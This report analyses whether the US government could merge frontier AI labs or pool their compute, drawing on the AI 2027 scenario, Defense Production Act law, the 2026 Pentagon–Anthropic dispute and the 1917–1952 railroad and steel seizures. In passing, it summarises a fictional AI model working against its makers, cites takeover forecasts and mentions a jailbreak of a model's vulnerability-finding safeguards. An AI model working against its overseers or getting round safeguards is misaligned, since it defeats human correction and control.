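# Could the United States Government Merge the Frontier AI Labs or Pool Their Computing Power?

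## What AI scenarios assume about merging American labs

In several published scenarios for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, the United States government consolidates the country's AI industry within months. It merges rival companies into one project or gives one company the others' data centres. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In the scenarios, this consolidation determines how far America leads China and who ends up giving the AI its orders. Whether a government could move that fast depends on statutes, contracts, owners and machines, which the scenarios mostly cover briefly.

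Frontier labs train the most capable AI models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that focus entirely on AI. Google, Meta and SpaceX also run other businesses, such as search, social networks and rockets, so a government that wanted only their AI labs would first have to separate them from the rest of the company.

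Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres and rent them out. The main American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent heavily from them, while Google has both its own data centres and its own lab. The data centres described as a lab's therefore often belong to another company, and a government that wants to reassign the chips has to deal with the owner as well as the lab.

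### Four steps under one name

Writers on the subject use "nationalization", "merger" and "Manhattan Project" almost interchangeably, though a government could be doing any of four rather different things.

Outright ownership means that the government acquires the company itself. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes this in case the labs fail commercially. It argues that the labs have little time to earn back what they spent, because the best models perform similarly and open-source and Chinese competitors, only a few months behind, give their models away. In the superintelligence scenarios, by contrast, the government steps in because a lab is too successful.

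In a forced merger, the government brings rival labs under one management by compelling them or by making the consequences of refusal too severe. Shareholders may keep their shares. Compute pooling is a smaller change, in which several companies use their chips for one project while the companies, their staff and their other products can stay separate. Control by contract leaves ownership unchanged. The government attaches conditions to the money it pays as a customer, such as security clearances for staff or seats on an oversight body.

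The looser term "soft nationalization" covers government control through contracts, rules, equity stakes or pressure, without full ownership. It can even be applied to a dispute with a single supplier over terms. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported that Fortune speculated that using the law would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production.

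The distinction matters for feasibility because different people can refuse each arrangement. Ownership requires a settlement with shareholders, and a merger requires managers and researchers who will work together. Pooling computing power faces resistance from the hyperscalers and the customers whose chips the project would take. A contract requires only one company that is willing to sign or frightened into signing.

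### *AI 2027*, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most detailed story of an American consolidation. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals trail it by three to nine months, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict events accurately and considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

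In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain shows its newest model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department in February 2027. Someone raises nationalization, and a staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. The President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that nationalizing would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and he settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's defense contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. By May the government, still acting through the contract, requires everyone who works on the models to obtain a security clearance within two months.

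A larger plan, which remains a contingency, dates from August, when officials can see that AI systems are doing most of the AI research. If America's lead comes under threat, the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would then rise from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent.

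In October, a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's best model is working against its makers, and Congress issues subpoenas. The government expands its contract again to create an Oversight Committee that includes both officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after intense employee protests, the only time in the American storyline that resistance from inside a company defeats the government.

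*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Consolidation happens in the "slowdown" ending, where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and OpenBrain spends October training a safer, weaker model while DeepCent catches up. In November, the President negotiates with the other AI companies, whose leaders agree to support "a form of soft nationalization" in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the five leading rivals' advanced AI programmes and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

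As in the August plan, OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. American companies together held 70% in August, so OpenBrain's rivals had about 50 points between them, and the sale moves about 30 of those to OpenBrain. The August plan was to take the compute from the rivals and give it to OpenBrain, whereas a sale implies that somebody pays. The companies also combine more than their compute. The President and other officials fill about half the seats on the enlarged committee, and the rest go to executives of OpenBrain and its former rivals, which the story by then calls "now-merged". Within a single month, the story uses one label for negotiation, compute pooling and something close to a forced merger.

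By December OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. By February 2028 this advantage has begun to give OpenBrain a lead, and superintelligence arrives in April.

The scenario implicitly assumes that the rival chief executives bargain as a group and all agree. It also assumes that no company challenges the sale in court and no hyperscaler objects on behalf of its other customers. The chips count towards OpenBrain's total within weeks, regardless of what software they ran or what contracts covered them before. Each of these assumptions might hold in a real emergency, but the scenario requires all of them to hold in the same month.

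In the Chinese half of the story, the General Secretary orders the nationalization of AI research in mid-2026. The labs begin sharing information at once, but fully merging their researchers around DeepCent takes about a year. The American president gets only a month, even though China's one-party state faces no shareholder suits. The shorter American timeline could be defended on the grounds that Washington had its plan ready from August and acted in a panic. That is a fair point, but having a plan would do little to resolve leases held by other parties.

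The group now called the AI Futures Project does not recommend the slowdown branch. It wrote the branch as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, and it does not endorse many of the choices in it. The group's actual recommendation, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes the opposite approach, with governments delaying superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

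AI Futures Project has also revised its premise of one dominant company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This makes the November bargain harder. A company nine months behind may trade its chips for a seat on a committee, but a company one month behind could reasonably ask to receive the chips instead. The government would have to choose which company gets them before it could start.

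### The Project, and the case against it

*AI 2027* built on an existing idea. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter called "The Project". He argued that no startup can handle superintelligence, so the national security state will step in, and some form of government AI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

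His account of the mechanism is vaguer than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He imagines the labs more or less voluntarily entering a relationship with the government like the one Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the Defense Department, perhaps through a joint venture that includes the cloud companies. In the terms above, this is control by contract, followed by pooling and a merger, and it does not require the government to own the labs outright.

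Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, disputed this picture later in 2024, arguing that government consolidation of frontier AI is legally, politically and practically unlikely. The industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s or any industry that Washington has nationalized. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth over a trillion dollars and have built their long-term strategies around their AI models, so taking away their labs would damage the companies and provoke massive resistance. The group instead expected soft nationalization, in which Washington would increase its control one policy at a time, through oversight, security rules, shareholdings or limits on compute, and would fully nationalize the labs only as a last resort.

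This argument is strongest where it separates ownership from control. If officials can get the security, military access and export restrictions they want by contract, buying the company adds little but cost. The argument is weaker where it appeals to American habits of free enterprise, because those habits describe how the government treats an ordinary industry. In the scenarios, the government believes that superintelligence is months away and that China may get there first. It might well override objections that look decisive today, but it would still face the practical problems of rewriting software and connecting one company's cluster to another's.

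The argument also largely doesn't apply to compute pooling. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route that doesn't require government ownership. Under the DPA, the government could compel companies to accept contracts and could control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If it monopolized the necessary compute, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, and the result would resemble nationalization without a transfer of shares. The paper notes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

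Other work from 2025 also treated a centralized project as a real possibility. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) included a "US National Project" among four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI, and considered it unacceptably dangerous. They listed how such a project could bring in other AI developers as a question that still needed research, which suggests how little anyone had worked out about the merging itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab executives, constitutional lawyers and data centre builders. It starts from the premise that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy."

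### How much time there is

The accounts differ most in the time they allow.

| Account | What the government does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, United States | Sells rivals' compute to the leader and forms a joint committee | About a month to a working project, about five to superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, China | Merges researchers and compute around one company | About a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Starts a national project by 2027 or 2028 | Roughly two years to superintelligence, by the end of the decade |
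| Convergence Analysis | Adds controls step by step | Roughly two to five years of growing involvement, with no merger expected |

For most of 2026, the longer timetables looked more relevant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecast changed abruptly on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's current rate of AI progress was about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate that AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold,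 which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the original story, the superhuman researcher appears in August 2027, the same month the White House first drafts its plan for the rivals' data centres.

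The forecast has moved this far in three months and could move back. The group's simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028, and under the most aggressive version of its own model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected widely varying reactions from elsewhere. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are sceptical.

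For anyone trying to merge the labs, the range of forecasts matters more than any single date. Patel's timetable gives Washington perhaps three years, enough to pass a statute and fight at least the first lawsuits. Under the AI Futures Project's timetable, a merger that began today and took as long as the fictional Chinese one would finish in December 2027, quite possibly after the superhuman AI researcher had arrived.

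## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The threat is the closest real counterpart so far to the orders in *AI 2027*, though the Pentagon asked for much less than a merger. It already had Anthropic's Claude models under contract and wanted the company to drop two restrictions on their use.

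### An ultimatum with a Friday deadline

The Pentagon originally accepted a contract with Anthropic that barred it from using Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under that language, the law is the only limit on what the military does with a model, so Anthropic would have had to give up both restrictions.

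Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave him until Friday to agree. The next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) described Hegseth's warning that if Anthropic refused, the DPA would let the government compel it to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

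Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) includes a chronology drawn from the later court opinion, and it lists no DPA order. Hegseth used procurement law instead. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk." Anthropic learned of the determination by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

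Rozenshtein pointed out, before either threat was carried out, that the two were hard to reconcile. To justify a DPA order, the government would have had to argue that Claude was so necessary to national defense that Anthropic could not be free to withhold it, but to justify the designation it had to argue that Claude was too risky to keep. After signing the designation, officials would have struggled to argue to a judge that national defense required Claude.

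James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who now teaches law at Syracuse University, has observed that having a power available sometimes gives the government enough leverage to get its way through consultation. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time of the ultimatum, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But the DPA threat failed against Anthropic, its only target, in a dispute over two contract clauses, and a president who wanted the company's chips would be asking for far more.

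### Two designations and two courts

The government based its March determination on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies keep risky suppliers out of their systems. It also made a parallel designation, and a different federal court has ruled on each.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the 2018-act designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of national-security risk the statute covers. Judge Henderson dissented.

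On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on the parallel designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different sort of threat. CCIA, a tech trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and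 leaves contractors uncertain.

The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This litigation is only a limited guide to how courts would treat a forced merger. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgment about a security risk, and government lawyers defending a DPA order would certainly cite that. But the case is about whom the government buys from. Ordering a company to hand over chips would be a much bigger intrusion than declining to buy from it, because the order would compel the company to act. A company that has publicly quarrelled with the administration could also claim that any such order was punishment.

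The timing of the ruling is more informative than its legal reasoning. The panel ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's determination and about three weeks after the 180-day removal period ended. If courts moved at that pace in the scenarios, most of the events would be over before the first appeal was decided. Delay helps whoever benefits from the conditions in force during the case, so much depends on whether a judge suspends the order at the start.

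### An export order that worked within hours

In June, the government quickly restricted what Anthropic could do without using the DPA. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The directive covered Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

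The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic cut off access for everyone worldwide the same day. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud division announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Dean Ball, a former White House official, concluded that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

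Officials gave no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic understood them to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought the results were minor and that other public models could achieve them. It called the order a misunderstanding, complied and started negotiating. Two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The controls on Fable 5 ended on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got the model back the next day.

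The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government thus used an export order to extract concessions in under three weeks from a company that had defied a DPA threat in February. The order is probably a more useful precedent than the DPA threat for a forced merger in the loose sense, where the government makes refusal too damaging for a company.

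This example has clear limits, though. The directive took a model away from its users but didn't transfer chips, code or researchers to anyone else. Making security commitments is also a much smaller concession than giving up a company. The directive took effect quickly because Anthropic chose to obey first and argue later, so no court ruled on whether the Commerce Department could use export controls this way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation. For years, such controls had mostly covered chips and the tools for making AI.

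### What the Act lets a president order

Three titles of the DPA remain in force. Title I lets the government compel companies to act. Title III lets it expand the supply of things it needs through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII covers several things, including information-gathering and voluntary agreements among competitors. President Biden used Title VII in a since-rescinded executive order that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein describes as an enormous escalation.

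Title I's central provision, section 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, grants three powers:

- With a priority order, also called a rated order, the government jumps the queue. The company must fill that order before its others. Agencies do this routinely, including for software and IT services.
- The president can require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept and perform a contract.
- Under the allocation power, he can distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defense requires.

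During the Korean War the government used its allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Baker has documented that the government has barely used the power since. He describes the wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching." The wording is very broad, and few judges have ruled on its limits.

Section 4511(b) requires the president to make two findings before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without dislocating the civilian market so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship". The first finding looks easy to make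 for AI chips, but the second is harder if the Pentagon could rent more of them at the market price.

A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets companies refuse a priority order on some grounds. They may refuse if the buyer will not meet their regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item they do not supply or a service they do not perform. They may also refuse to sell something they make only for their own use and have not sold in the past two years. But the department can order a company to accept anyway, so these grounds protect a supplier better against an overreaching procurement officer than against a determined president.

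Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term would concern its executives. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. Section 707 also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because it protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that broke its contract with one lab to obey the president would have a strong defense if the lab sued.

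### Existing products and new ones

Rozenshtein's analysis of the Anthropic threat depends on whether the government was demanding a product that already existed. Officials could argue that it was, because Claude without the two restrictions is the same model with the same capabilities, sold on different terms, and the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one a version of Claude without them.

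If Anthropic is right about that, the next question is whether the DPA can make a company supply something it does not ordinarily make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that if Congress meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Bullock does not consider either side's argument conclusive. Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government on the contractual restrictions because the allocation language is so broad.

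He thinks the government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of those cases, saying the FBI wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute, so the government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA. Anthropic could also raise a First Amendment defense by arguing that training a model involves editorial choices, but courts have not settled whether it does.

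The major questions doctrine underlies all of these arguments. Under it, courts expect Congress to grant vast powers clearly, and they are sceptical when the executive claims such powers from ambiguous statutory text. The Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can reasonably reply that Congress plainly authorised some compulsion, because the DPA exists to direct the economy. That reply gets weaker as the government's demands move away from ordinary purchasing.

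### A law on short extensions

Title I is also temporary. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 extended the DPA from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Public Law 119–103), printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended it to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

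The administration kept using the Act after the extension. On October 22 President Trump invoked it to expand petroleum capacity, as EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported. The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described an award for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Both uses involved federal money. They show that the government still uses the Act to pay companies, but they are little evidence of whether it could compel an unwilling one.

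If Congress misses the December date, most of the Act will lapse, as it did from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Given the size of those votes, a long lapse seems unlikely in a real emergency, but a plan that depends on the DPA still requires Congress to renew the Act every few months.

A longer renewal might come with narrower powers. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of a material's general civilian distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill. These limits would do little to stop the president in *AI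 2027*, who could declare the emergency himself and needs the chips for about five months.

### Five demands on a lab

Merging the labs could involve anything from borrowing some of their chips to taking over the companies. The DPA gives the government good legal grounds for borrowing chips but hardly any for a takeover.

The mildest demand is for government work to get priority on a lab's chips. The government would place a priority order, using the part of Title I that nobody seriously disputes. The lab's best answer is that it sells access to finished models and keeps the chips for its own use. That argument is reasonable for a lab but wouldn't work well for its cloud provider. Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips as a business, so the government could send the order to them, and the lab would have to wait like any other customer. The companies could then dispute only the size of the order.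 An order for a tenth of a data centre looks like procurement, but an order for all of it starts to look like control of the civilian market, which requires the two findings.

*AI 2027* relies on the government giving a rival's cloud capacity to a favoured lab, which the government could attempt in two ways. First, it could give the favoured lab a rated defense contract. Under the Commerce Department's rules, contractors pass their rating down to their suppliers, so the lab could itself place priority orders with the cloud companies. Second, the president could issue an allocation order directly. The department's rules already provide for orders that divert facilities from one purpose to another. Government lawyers would argue that chips, like copper in 1951, are a scarce input that the military needs more than the civilian market does.

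The losing lab would reply that rationing copper spread a shortage across a whole industry, whereas this order takes computing power from one named company to strengthen its direct competitor. It would argue that Congress never clearly approved this, citing the major questions doctrine and 70 years in which presidents barely used the power. It would also challenge the hardship finding. The lab has the stronger argument about what Congress intended, but the text of the law favors the government. A judge might well refuse to freeze the order if officials testified that China was weeks from superintelligence. However, the story goes beyond Title I if the president "sells" OpenBrain the hardware itself and not just the use of it, because the power to allocate does not cover a transfer of ownership.

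The government could try to demand a lab's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its lawyers would argue that the lab already supplies the model every day, and that a copy of the weights is the same product in another form. The Act supports this argument by counting technical information among the materials it covers, and a lab that surrenders a copy still has the original. The lab would answer that customers buy the model's outputs and never the weights. That puts the weights within two of the regulation's grounds for refusal, because the lab does not supply them and keeps them for its own use. Baker's reading supports the lab here more strongly than it supported Anthropic in February. The lab's position improves further if the copy goes to a competitor, because the weights are valuable mainly while nobody else has them.

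An order to stop a competitor's training has a surprisingly good basis in the statute's text. The power to allocate facilities "to such extent" as the president thinks fit could include an extent of zero, and the Commerce Department's rules provide for orders to stop production or the use of particular facilities. The company would argue that Title I exists to get things made and delivered, that an order that produces nothing for the military and only removes a rival is really industrial policy, and that a court should want clear words from Congress before allowing it. The government might answer that the halt frees chips for defense work, but that would make this another demand for cloud capacity, like the previous one.

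The government might not use the DPA. The June directive stopped foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using two models. A similar order covering a model still in training could immediately remove much of a research team, and the company would have to continue without them or stop.

The DPA does not let the government take a company from unwilling owners. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, in Title II, but Congress let it expire in 1953 along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit. Title I does not mention taking ownership of a company or its shares. At most, the government could use Title III money to buy a stake from a willing seller, and H.R. 7688 would set limits on such equity investments. To take a lab from owners who refused to sell, the president would need a different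 statute or a new one, or would have to claim a constitutional power to seize it, as Harry Truman tried to do with the steel mills in 1952.

The lapse of Title II also gives companies an argument against the lesser demands. If allocation already let a president take a factory and give it to someone else, Congress had little reason to write a separate requisition power in the same Act, or to let that power lapse. The government's answer is that allocation has always directed how an owner uses its property, while requisition replaces the owner. That distinction is sound for an order covering some of a company's chips for a few months. It is much less convincing for an order that gives a rival all of them with no end date, since the company would then own a data centre that it could not use, rent out or realistically sell.

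## Railroads in 1917 and steel mills in 1952

President Woodrow Wilson took over the country's railroads in December 1917 and kept them for 26 months. President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 and had to give them back after 55 days. Both acted during a war and relied on the industry's own managers to run them. But Congress had already passed a law that allowed Wilson's takeover, while Truman claimed the power without one.

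### Two days to take control

Wilson's authority to seize the railroads came from a paragraph of the Army Appropriations Act of August 1916. In wartime, it allowed the president, through the Secretary of War, to take possession of any transportation system and use it to move troops and war material or for other emergency purposes.

President Wilson waited more than eight months after Congress declared war before seizing the railroads. A committee of five railroad executives spent most of 1917 trying to coordinate the rival lines voluntarily, but by the end of the year loaded cars were blocking the eastern terminals. *Financial History* (2024) explains that the government could either suspend antitrust law and let the companies pool their traffic themselves, or seize the railroads. Wilson (1917) ordered the seizure in a proclamation dated December 26, and federal control began at noon on December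 28.

The railroad system had nearly 400,000 miles of track, 2,905 companies and 1.7 million workers, according to William McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918). Wilson had put McAdoo, who was also Treasury Secretary, in charge of the new Railroad Administration. McAdoo could take control in two days because he changed very little at first. Shareholders kept their shares, crews kept their jobs and the trains kept running.

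McAdoo then divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railway executive in charge of each. These directors and the federal managers below them had to give up their posts with the railroad companies, because McAdoo wanted them to answer only to the government. Many of the managers were former officers of the same companies. The presidents who stayed with the companies looked after the interests of shareholders and creditors but had no say in operations.

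### Months to see a benefit

Under a single administration, rival companies had no reason to keep customers and equipment to themselves. McAdoo let Baltimore & Ohio trains use the Pennsylvania Railroad's terminal in New York, so their passengers no longer had to finish the journey by ferry. Travellers could use a ticket on any line that served their destination. Freight took the shortest route, whoever owned the track, and one new route from Los Angeles to Dallas saved over 500 miles. Managers cancelled duplicate passenger trains, closed competing ticket offices and bought supplies together. *Financial History* reports that they also reallocated 850,000 freight cars.

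McAdoo went further with the express companies, which carried parcels on the railroads' trains. He consolidated the four largest, including American and Wells Fargo, into one company for as long as federal control lasted. The new company signed a contract that gave the Railroad Administration just over half of its gross revenue. This was the closest the episode came to a forced merger. McAdoo had strong leverage because the express companies couldn't operate without the trains he controlled. A government that controlled the big data centres would have similar leverage over any lab that rented them.

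The benefits took much longer than two days to appear. In January 1918 the weather was terrible and the railroads were, in McAdoo's words, "practically at a standstill." They loaded 79,000 fewer cars of coal than in January 1917. Coal loadings recovered in February, and by April the main railroads were carrying 8.9% more freight than a year earlier, with 5.1% more cars. Exporters still had 28,000 carloads waiting at the North Atlantic ports in early May, down from 41,000 on January 1. The eastern lines had started the year with about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, and McAdoo reported in September that this backlog was gone. The railroads were short 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 but had a mild surplus a year later.

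McAdoo was reporting on his own work, and some of the improvement must have come from the end of a severe winter. Even by his account, the measurable gains took three or four months, and he had made many of his changes only in the two months before the report. Plans also remained tentative until Congress provided money in March.

The fastest changes gave people access to equipment that was already compatible, since one company's freight cars could run on another's track. Standardising the equipment took much longer. The railroads had about 2,000 styles of freight car, which McAdoo's staff reduced to 12 for new orders. They ordered 100,000 of the new cars but did not expect the first deliveries until September, and the old cars would stay in service for years.

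### What the owners received

Congress settled the terms almost three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918. The president could guarantee each railroad an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, as calculated by the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. During federal control, the government kept any income above the guaranteed payment and covered any shortfall. It also had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it had found it.

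An owner who rejected the offer could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. In the meantime, the president could pay up to 90% of the estimated compensation. These provisions let the government run the trains while compensation was still in dispute. McAdoo was still negotiating the standard contract with the companies in September, eight months after he took control, but the unfinished negotiations did not affect his authority.

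The formula suited an established industry with steady profits. A frontier lab that had lost money for three years would get nothing under it, however highly investors valued the lab. But the Act allowed a different payment where recent investment had not yet raised earnings, and a lab's lawyers would ask for something similar.

McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25% to cover higher wages and other costs, but the government still lost money. A later director general put the loss at an estimated $1,123.5 million, *Time* reported. Congress also guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after they got their railroads back, which cost another $536 million. Together the two sums equal about 8% of the face value of all the railroads' stocks and bonds in 1916.

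The Act limited federal control to no more than 21 months after the ratification of a peace treaty. The companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, almost 16 months after the fighting ended. The Railroad Administration then spent years settling accounts, and the government formally abolished it in 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

The railroads are a good precedent for compute pooling. The government combined competitors' equipment without buying the companies, took control in days and argued about the price later. But Wilson had a declared war and a statute written for exactly this kind of property. He also offered guaranteed earnings to companies in serious trouble, which probably explains why the owners focused on the contract rather than on trying to stop him.

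### Truman's 55 days

In the spring of 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. The union called a strike for April 9. On April 8, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them open. Sawyer told the company presidents to go on running their mills as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

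The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered the government to stop, and an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to take the case, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

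The Supreme Court ruled on the 1952 steel seizure far faster than the appeals court ruled on Anthropic's supply-chain designation. If the courts moved that fast again, the Supreme Court would rule on the November compute transfer described in *AI 2027* by January, three months before superintelligence arrives in that scenario.

But a ruling against the government would be harder to carry out than it was in 1952. Sawyer gave back mills that had barely changed, because their managers had stayed. A court could order OpenBrain to return its rivals' chips, but it couldn't undo two months of training on them.

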